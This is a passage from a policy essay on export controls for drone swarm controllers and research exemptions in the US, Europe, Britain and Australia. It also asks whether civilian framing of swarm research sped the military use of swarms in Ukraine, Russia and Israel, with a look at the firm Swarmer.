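The release has limited effect for swarms because, under Note 2, it does not apply to anything listed elsewhere on the Munitions List, and paragraph (h)(12) lists swarm controllers. In the crop-survey example, the aircraft could move to the EAR, but a controller that meets the swarming test would stay under ITAR regardless of what the contract said about crop surveys. A drone specially designed to carry that controller might also stay under ITAR, because paragraph (a)(5) lists drones "specially designed to incorporate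 a defense article". An off-the-shelf quadcopter, such as those the Raytheon team bought for OFFSET, would be less likely to meet that description.

The University of Nebraska's "mothership" might fall under another entry, paragraph (h)(6), which lists systems for launching drones from aircraft in flight. In 2016 a commenter proposed criteria for excluding some of these systems, but the Department of State refused because it regarded launching drones in flight as a military capability.

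### Purpose, paperwork and customers

Outside that note, a civilian purpose has little force under ITAR. Under the 2013 rules, the intended use of an item after export, military or civilian, "by itself, is not a factor" in whether ITAR applies. To decide whether an item matches the list, officials consider its form, fit, function and performance. For software, form includes the algorithms. The same coordination code should therefore get the same classification whether it is used in a rescue swarm or an attack swarm.

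For some components, records of intended use can still affect whether controls apply. Many entries cover a part only if it was "specially designed" for a listed item. Developers can avoid such an entry by showing that they always meant the part for both listed and unlisted products, or for general use. They need documents from the time of development, such as contracts, marketing plans or patent declarations. An early statement that a motor mount was for farm drones as well as military ones could therefore help keep it outside such an entry years later. A similar statement would not exempt a swarm controller, because paragraph (h)(12) covers swarm controllers by name, whether or not they were specially designed.

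Evidence of civilian customers seems to count for more than a stated purpose. In 2013 a commenter argued that a folding wing was not inherently military because a company had developed one for commercial use, although it had not sold any. The Department of State kept folding wings on the list, saying they had "no demonstrated commercial application". It used the same reasoning three years later in its reply about commercial swarm controllers.

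Large underwater robots had a better case, since oceanographers and oil companies already used them. In its final 2025 rule, the Department of State kept certain models above 3,000 pounds on the list because they would be easy to turn into weapons after a sale. But it also created a licence exemption for some of them, partly because they suited scientific research so well. In September 2026 it narrowed the control itself.

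Swarm developers who want similar treatment will probably have to show that farmers or fire services use their controllers. Almost no civilian swarms are on the market, so it is harder to get swarm controllers off the military list.

The second half of the fifth premise, that exports get through partly because of the civilian label, is therefore true only of some Pentagon-funded aircraft. Most university swarm research is exempt from export controls under provisions about publication, which openly military projects can also use.

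### The 2018 notice

In November 2018 the Commerce Department considered extending export controls to more of the field. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) asked for comments on 14 broad categories of technology that might be essential to national security. "Swarming technology" was listed under robotics, beside micro-drones, self-assembling robots and "smart dust". At that time the EAR restricted exports of these technologies only to embargoed countries, state supporters of terrorism and certain users, or for certain uses.

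Congress had told the government to consider how far other countries had developed a technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether it would slow the technology's spread abroad. The first and third factors weighed against controlling swarming, since Chinese laboratories were already publishing on it. In the notice, the government also promised not to extend controls to fundamental research. A new control would therefore have applied mainly to unpublished company software that ITAR did not already cover, such as programs for coordinating ground robots.

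BIS expected the review to lead to proposed entries on the dual-use list, but no entry for swarming seems to have followed. In 2026 BIS instead eased controls on civil drones and related technology.

### Narrower exemptions abroad

European Union law exempts information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which it defines as work to gain knowledge of fundamental principles that is not primarily directed towards a practical aim. A proof that a flock will never break apart would be basic research, but a project to put out forest fires with drones probably would not. Naming a civilian use can therefore weaken a European researcher's claim to the exemption. The American exemption is wider because it also covers applied research.

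In Europe too, an intention to publish may not be enough to exempt research from export controls. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending a paper on bird flu to an American journal. However, the EU has no general rule on deemed exports. A professor in Munich can usually explain a controlled design to a Chinese student there, but would need a licence to email the same design to China. In non-binding guidance from 2021, the European Commission recommends that research organisations screen projects and partners and train their staff.

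Britain also checks people, requiring many foreign postgraduates and researchers to get a government certificate under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they start work in listed subjects. The scheme covered weapons of mass destruction when it began in 2007 and now also covers advanced conventional military technology. Citizens of EU countries, the United States and several other allies are exempt. Officials consider both the applicant and the proposed research, so calling a project civilian does not remove the need for a certificate. The scheme is stricter than the American exemption in one important way, because it can bar someone from a project whose results will all be public.

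Australia moved closer to the American system with a 2024 law that made it an offence to supply controlled technology without a permit to certain foreigners in the country. The law exempts citizens of listed friendly countries and, after universities raised concerns, includes an exception for fundamental research.

The American system is unusual in having both a specific military entry for swarm controllers and a broad exemption for research. European, British and Australian dual-use controls are based on the Wassenaar list, whose drone entry does not mention coordination. These controls may therefore not cover ordinary swarm algorithms at all, however narrow their research exemptions are.

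### Should the exemption cover swarm research?

Universities have defended the American exemption since the Cold War. In 1985 President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 made it national policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. The government was to classify any federally funded research it needed to keep secret. The rule is fairly clear for researchers because they can usually tell from a contract whether they are free to publish.

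The most practical argument for the exemption is that licence reviews are slow. Oklahoma State University tells researchers that a review can take up to 18 months, twice as long as the University of Maryland's OFFSET contract. A professor who had to wait that long for each foreign student would probably stop hiring foreign students for swarm projects, or stop doing the projects. Either would considerably harm a field that depends on doctoral students.

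The security case against the exemption is that it depends on openness and ignores danger. Under Righetti and Boulanin's approach, a mature software package deserves more caution than a theory paper, yet American export law can exempt both if the researchers publish them. Students also learn things in the laboratory that never reach the paper. Supporters of tighter rules could reasonably say that the exemption was designed for published results and that nobody monitors this other learning.

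This argument is weaker for military-funded research, because a sponsor such as DARPA can end the exemption at any time by requiring approval of every paper or excluding foreign students. If it leaves a swarm project open, it has presumably judged that the benefits of open research outweigh the risks. Research with civil or private funding has no such check, since it is not the NSF's role to judge what would help a foreign army.

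One modest reform would be to ask civil funders to review mature swarm software before its first release, leaving papers and teaching unaffected. Few projects would qualify for review, but the reviewers would need enough technical knowledge to recognise them.

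## Would military swarms have spread anyway?

Reviewing or relabelling civilian research would slow the spread of military swarms only if, without that research or its civilian label, armed forces would have had fewer swarms or had them later. This sixth premise is the hardest to test because the spread has other good explanations. War creates demand, shops sell the hardware cheaply, and defence companies and military laboratories do the difficult integration.

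### War, cheap parts and defence engineers

Ukraine has the most obvious need for swarms. It has fewer soldiers than Russia, and machines increasingly hold its front line, according to Livingstone's *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026). In Malay Mail's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?* (2026), an AFP report, deputy commander-in-chief Andrii Lebedenko says the main purpose of swarms is to save soldiers' lives. War also attracts investors. Shares in Swarmer, the company behind Ukraine's best-known swarm software, rose nearly 1,000% in their first three trading sessions in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Drone Tech Maker’s 1,000% Surge Shows Latest Wall Street Fad* (2026) reports that market watchers linked the rise to the war in Iran.

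Righetti and Boulanin call the falling price of commercial drones "certainly the main enabling factor" in Ukraine's conversion of civilian drones, and add that 3D printing and open software helped. How a university labels its research does not affect drone prices. But an army that buys cheap drones still needs a way to coordinate them, and defence contractors did most of the coordination work at Fort Campbell.

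The civilian label may still have helped military swarms spread. An army that wanted swarms, and could buy cheap drones and hire a contractor, might save a year because a student wrote some of the code believing it was for flood rescue.

### Verbruggen's case that transfer is difficult

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often argue that civilian innovation makes a ban urgent, while their opponents argue that it makes a ban impractical. Both assume that armed forces can easily adopt civilian technology. *The Role of Civilian Innovation* (Verbruggen, 2019) uses theories of technology transfer to argue that obtaining and using this technology is harder than people assume.

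Some obstacles arise before an army has the technology. Many companies find defence contracts too small to justify the paperwork, according to Utrecht University's summary of the article. Staff may also refuse work that managers want, as Google employees did over Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The civilian and defence industries have different business practices and few social ties.

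Adapting civilian technology for military use is another obstacle. Verbruggen writes that developers can't take a finished program, "change the names of a few variables and add a machine gun to it". They need training data from war, which is hard to collect and label, and war seldom follows a routine. The coverage formula is easy to repurpose, but RISE's engineers spent years building a working system, which is consistent with her argument.

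If Verbruggen is right, critics of dual-use research probably overestimate how much of it reaches weapons. But her argument also suggests that the label could matter, because one obstacle she identifies is the reluctance of civilian engineers, which a civilian description might overcome.

### Many drones, fewer swarms

Combat in Ukraine since 2024 is the best test of these arguments, but only some of the operations that people call swarming involve drones that coordinate with each other. This confusion predates the war. Verbruggen noted in 2021 that journalists had reported swarms over Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020, and in a Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy, which actually involved several remotely controlled drones.

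Ukrainian units use a tactic they call "mass effect", in which several drones attack together to confuse or overwhelm defenders. CSET's *The Future of Drones in Ukraine* explains that each drone has its own pilot. Nobody had rigorously tested the tactic, but participants at the conference CSET describes expected it to work well, if only because the sound of drones frightens soldiers.

Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, assigns one pilot to as many as five heavy bombers. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that the targets are 35 to 60 kilometres away, more than 25 minutes' flight in each direction. Software plans the routes, and the pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes to line up its strike. If each connection takes five minutes, five pilots flying one bomber each would spend at least 275 minutes in total, while one pilot connecting to each bomber in turn would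 spend 25. This would save about nine-tenths of the pilots' time without requiring the bombers to communicate with each other.

Ukraine's defence ministry is expanding a similar method for cargo. According to its *Multi-drone control* (2026), an operator marks an area on a map and the system calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite positioning. The operator can switch between them with one click and steers by hand only in the last minutes. The ministry reports that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but it doesn't give the number of deliveries or discuss other possible reasons for the increase. It also doesn't describe the drones making any decisions among themselves.

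Swarmer's system comes closer to the definition of a swarm. In a typical mission, a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position and two drones with explosives follow. Once a person has marked the area, the drones decide which of them will attack and when, according to The Decoder.

| Operation | Drones and people | Who decides which drone strikes or delivers |
|---|---|---|
| "Mass effect" attack | Several drones, one pilot each | The pilots |
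| Lasar's Group raid | Up to five bombers, one pilot | The pilot |
| Cargo flights | A group of drones, one operator | The operator |
| Swarmer strike | Usually three drones, three people | The drones, within an area a person has marked |

A shortage of soldiers therefore explains why armies want software that lets one person manage several drones, but not why they would want swarms in particular. In the first three operations, an army gets much of what it wants without the methods that swarm laboratories study.

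### How far Swarmer has got

Most public accounts of Swarmer in combat rely on the company or on a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) retells that report. An officer said his unit had used the system more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had launched eight at once, and tests had involved up to 25. The software reduced the crew from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. With three drones, this is still one person per drone, so the saving becomes large only if the same crew can manage more drones.

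The company's mission total is much larger and harder to interpret. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) reports that it had reached 82,000 by October 2025, and Fink and Westlake put it above 100,000 eleven months later. If both figures are close to the true totals, the rate fell from about 4,600 missions a month to about 1,600, though the apparent fall may only reflect the company's preference for round numbers. Alex Fink, its US chief executive, also told AFP that the software works in two ways. People can choose the targets and leave the strikes to the drones, or the software can just bring several drones to an area, where human pilots take over. A mission of the second kind may involve little more coordination than a Lasar's Group raid.

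Swarmer also appears to be a small business. In 2025 it lost $8.5 million on revenue of $310,000, according to RazomUA's *Swarmer heads to Nasdaq*. The head of Sine Engineering, another Ukrainian drone company, estimates that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. At that price, Swarmer's 2025 revenue would have bought between 100 and 155 drones.

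Ukrainian officials are more cautious than the company. In May 2026 Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told AFP that swarms were in the "testing phase", while Lebedenko described small but growing projects and thought mass deployment was possible in the coming years. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes autonomy software for individual drones, called swarms "totally overhyped". The same month, Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, saw clear progress but found nobody willing to predict when swarms would fully arrive. Small groups of coordinating drones have certainly fought in Ukraine, and quite often, but the evidence does not show that they are widely used.

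### From doorbells to the front

Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's chief executive, came to swarms from consumer technology. Before Russia's full-scale invasion, he led the artificial intelligence department at the Ukrainian arm of Ring, Amazon's smart doorbell and home security business. After Ukraine mobilised, he and a colleague decided to build a distributed operating system for robots, according to The Air Current's *Company profile Swarmer*.

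Kupriienko and Fink founded Swarmer in May 2023, and its software was used in combat by April 2024. A photo caption in Euromaidan Press dates the first test of the swarm technology to 2020. The caption may be wrong, or it may refer to work the founders did before they had a company. If it refers to earlier work, the war led them to turn an existing project into a weapon rather than start a new one.

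Eleven months is very fast, which counts against the first half of Verbruggen's argument. The obstacles she described are weaker in an invaded country. Engineers who might once have refused military work had a strong reason to volunteer, and soldiers and programmers had good reason to talk to each other. Money is a partial exception, because American funds had put $17.9 million into Swarmer by autumn 2025, far more than it earned from customers that year. That investment helped it survive despite the small defence contracts that Verbruggen expected to deter companies.

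Her second point, that adaptation is hard, has held up better. Early missions overloaded the networks, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, and RISE's first experiments had a similar problem. In September 2025 Kupriienko told Defense One (2025) that he wanted to move to hundreds of drones and add ground robots, including robotic grenade launchers. A year later, Militarnyi's largest example of a coordinating group still had twenty-five drones.

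Ukraine is also an imperfect test of the claims in an article about autonomous weapons. Fink says Swarmer does not want its systems to decide what counts as a valid target, so coordinated attacks have advanced faster than the use of machines to make that decision.

The university contribution to Swarmer is hard to trace. Auction and consensus algorithms have been in textbooks for years, and a company can use them without crediting anyone. Swarmer's founders presumably learned some of what they knew at universities. The best-documented academic contribution at the front is still PX4, the autopilot from Zurich, which flies individual aircraft. The civilian experience that led to Swarmer was in consumer electronics, and no rule about how universities describe swarm research would have affected that.

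### Russia and Israel

Russia's use of swarms is more doubtful. Its Shahed raids are mostly salvos on assigned routes. AFP quotes Kateryna Bondar, of the American think tank CSIS, who wrote in April 2026 that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". A single autonomous system is not a swarm, though it may be an important step in military AI. Russia had a swarm project called Flock 93, but in 2021 Verbruggen listed it among military efforts that had not yet produced a true swarm. Russia may have made progress since then in secret, so the lack of good evidence is only a weak reason to think its forces don't use swarms.

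Israel is a better example of development with close military involvement from the start. Israeli media reported that the army had used a drone swarm over Gaza in May 2021, three months after Verbruggen wrote that no true swarm had yet been used in combat, though public accounts give few details of how the drones coordinated. Her 2019 article treated Israel as an exception to her argument. According to Utrecht University's summary, 90% of Israeli technology workers are veterans because of conscription, so they know what soldiers need and cooperation is relatively straightforward.

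Labeling research civilian can add little to the spread of military swarms where most engineers have already served in the military. However, the 90% figure covers the whole technology sector and doesn't show who wrote Israel's swarm software. The US Air Force's 1998 swarm plan is stronger evidence that the military pursued swarms on its own initiative.

### What the publication record can't explain

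In 2022, *Analyse der Entwicklungstreiber militärischer Schwarmdrohnen durch Natural Language Processing* tried to identify the "drivers" of research on military swarm drones, meaning the authors and countries that publish most, not the causes of the research. Its author, Manuel Mundt, searched the database Lens.org for works since 2003 whose titles or abstracts combined "swarm" with a word for drones and a word such as "military" or "combat". He found 946 records, and 845 remained after he removed duplicates and records without abstracts. He then used word weights, much as Gao and Ding did for Estonian grants, to see which topics stood out in each country.

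Publications rose steeply from 2012, peaked in 2019 and 2020, and then fell. This boom came before the full-scale war in Ukraine, so the war can explain the rush to use swarms but not the earlier interest in studying them. The fall is less certain than the rise, because Mundt collected his data before the end of 2022 and databases often add papers late.

The ranking of countries is even weaker. Only 360 of the 946 records named a country. The United States came first, followed by Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, China and Egypt. This looks like a list of academic publishers' home countries: Elsevier is Dutch, Springer is German, MDPI is Swiss and Hindawi began in Egypt. Mundt writes of the countries where works appeared, so his ranking may show where the journals have their offices instead of where the researchers work. That would also explain why China came only sixth, although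 ASPI puts it far ahead in highly cited papers on drones and swarming.

The search terms are the main limitation for the sixth premise. Critics worry about the influence of papers that present a swarm purely as a rescue tool, but the search would miss these papers because their titles and abstracts would not mention the military.

### Comparisons that could isolate the label

A researcher could pair swarm projects of the same kind, year, country and maturity, one described as civilian and the other as military, and compare how often each led to defence contracts, reused code and graduates hired by weapon makers. The pairs would also have to match on funding, because the Pentagon is likely to follow up on research it paid for. Even then, engineers who chose the civilian description may differ from the others in ways that affect the result.

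Random assignment would solve that problem, at least for recruitment. An experimenter could show engineering students the same swarm project, labeled for use in either floods or combat, and record who applied. This would measure the label's effect on recruitment much better than the Indian contest did, because the contest changed the task along with the theme. It would not show whether the extra recruits affected what armies eventually got.

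**Before and after a rule change.** The main danger here is that something else changed at the same time. Suppose that a state bans civil clauses at its universities, as Bavaria did in 2024, and that the share of their swarm projects with a defence partner rises from 10% to 18%. Over the same years the share in other states rises from 10% to 15%. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is standard:

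effect of the ban = (18 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 3 percentage points

Without the comparison, the ban would seem to account for all 8 points, although 5 probably came from the war in Ukraine and larger defence budgets. The method assumes that the shares would have risen equally everywhere without the ban, which a researcher can partly check by seeing whether they rose equally in earlier years. German universities may also have too few swarm projects to detect a difference of 3 points. And if few Bavarian universities had a clause before the ban, the ban could have almost no effect even if clauses matter a great deal.

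Since April 2014, some Pentagon-funded aircraft have been able to move from ITAR to milder export rules if their contracts include a statement that they are being developed for both civil and military applications. If that statement became common soon afterwards in contracts for otherwise similar drones, it would show that sponsors and universities were using the dual-use label for its legal effect. It would show an effect on proliferation only if those drones then reached more foreign users. Swarm controllers would be a poor test because ITAR usually covers them with or without the statement.

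**Universities with and without civil clauses.** A civil clause restricts who sponsors research and what it aims to do, as well as how it is described, so it should affect military transfer more than a label would. If universities with clauses supplied about as many methods and engineers to defence companies as similar universities without them, changing the description alone would be unlikely to achieve more. A large difference would be harder to interpret, because the clause might have worked by keeping out military money, and universities that adopt one may already have been less interested in defence work.

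### Whether, when and for whom

The label could affect whether military swarms exist, how soon they arrive, and who gets them. The first effect is the easiest to rule out, because several governments started swarm programmes openly, and the war in Ukraine would have given any country with programmers and cheap drones a reason to try.

An effect on timing is more plausible, but the time saved by the civilian label is only part of the time saved by the research. Suppose an army fields a swarm after eight years. It would have needed 12 without any university research, and nine if the same research had been openly described as military. The research then saved four years, only one of which was due to the label. The label could also save no time or even cause a delay. An American team that describes its swarm as military from the start can apply for the Pentagon money that pays for most development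 work on campus, and may finish sooner than a team that spends years looking for a fire service to buy its prototype.

The eleven months Swarmer took to assemble a first system in wartime don't settle whether military swarms would have spread anyway, because they leave out the decades other people spent working out the methods and building the autopilots.

Access to swarms depends increasingly on an openly military market. Fink and Westlake name two rivals to Swarmer's software, Auterion's Nemyx and Helsing's Altra, and urge NATO to write common standards for such systems. A government that can buy one of these has little need to search university repositories. Price may hold some buyers back. Sine Engineering estimates that a swarming attack drone costs three to four times as much as a $700 piloted night drone with automatic target lock, so it has to do the work of at least three or four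 of them to justify its price. The company says one automated drone can replace up to ten in difficult missions, but it sells the technology and so benefits from the claim.

No reputable company will supply Nemyx to an armed group or a state under embargo, but these users can download whatever a laboratory has published. For them, it matters whether researchers would have released the same code if they had openly described it as military. American law lets researchers release such code if the sponsor agrees, and the US Army has published robot software of its own. Comparing how often civilian and military projects release working swarm code, at the same level of maturity, would show whether the label affects what these users can get.
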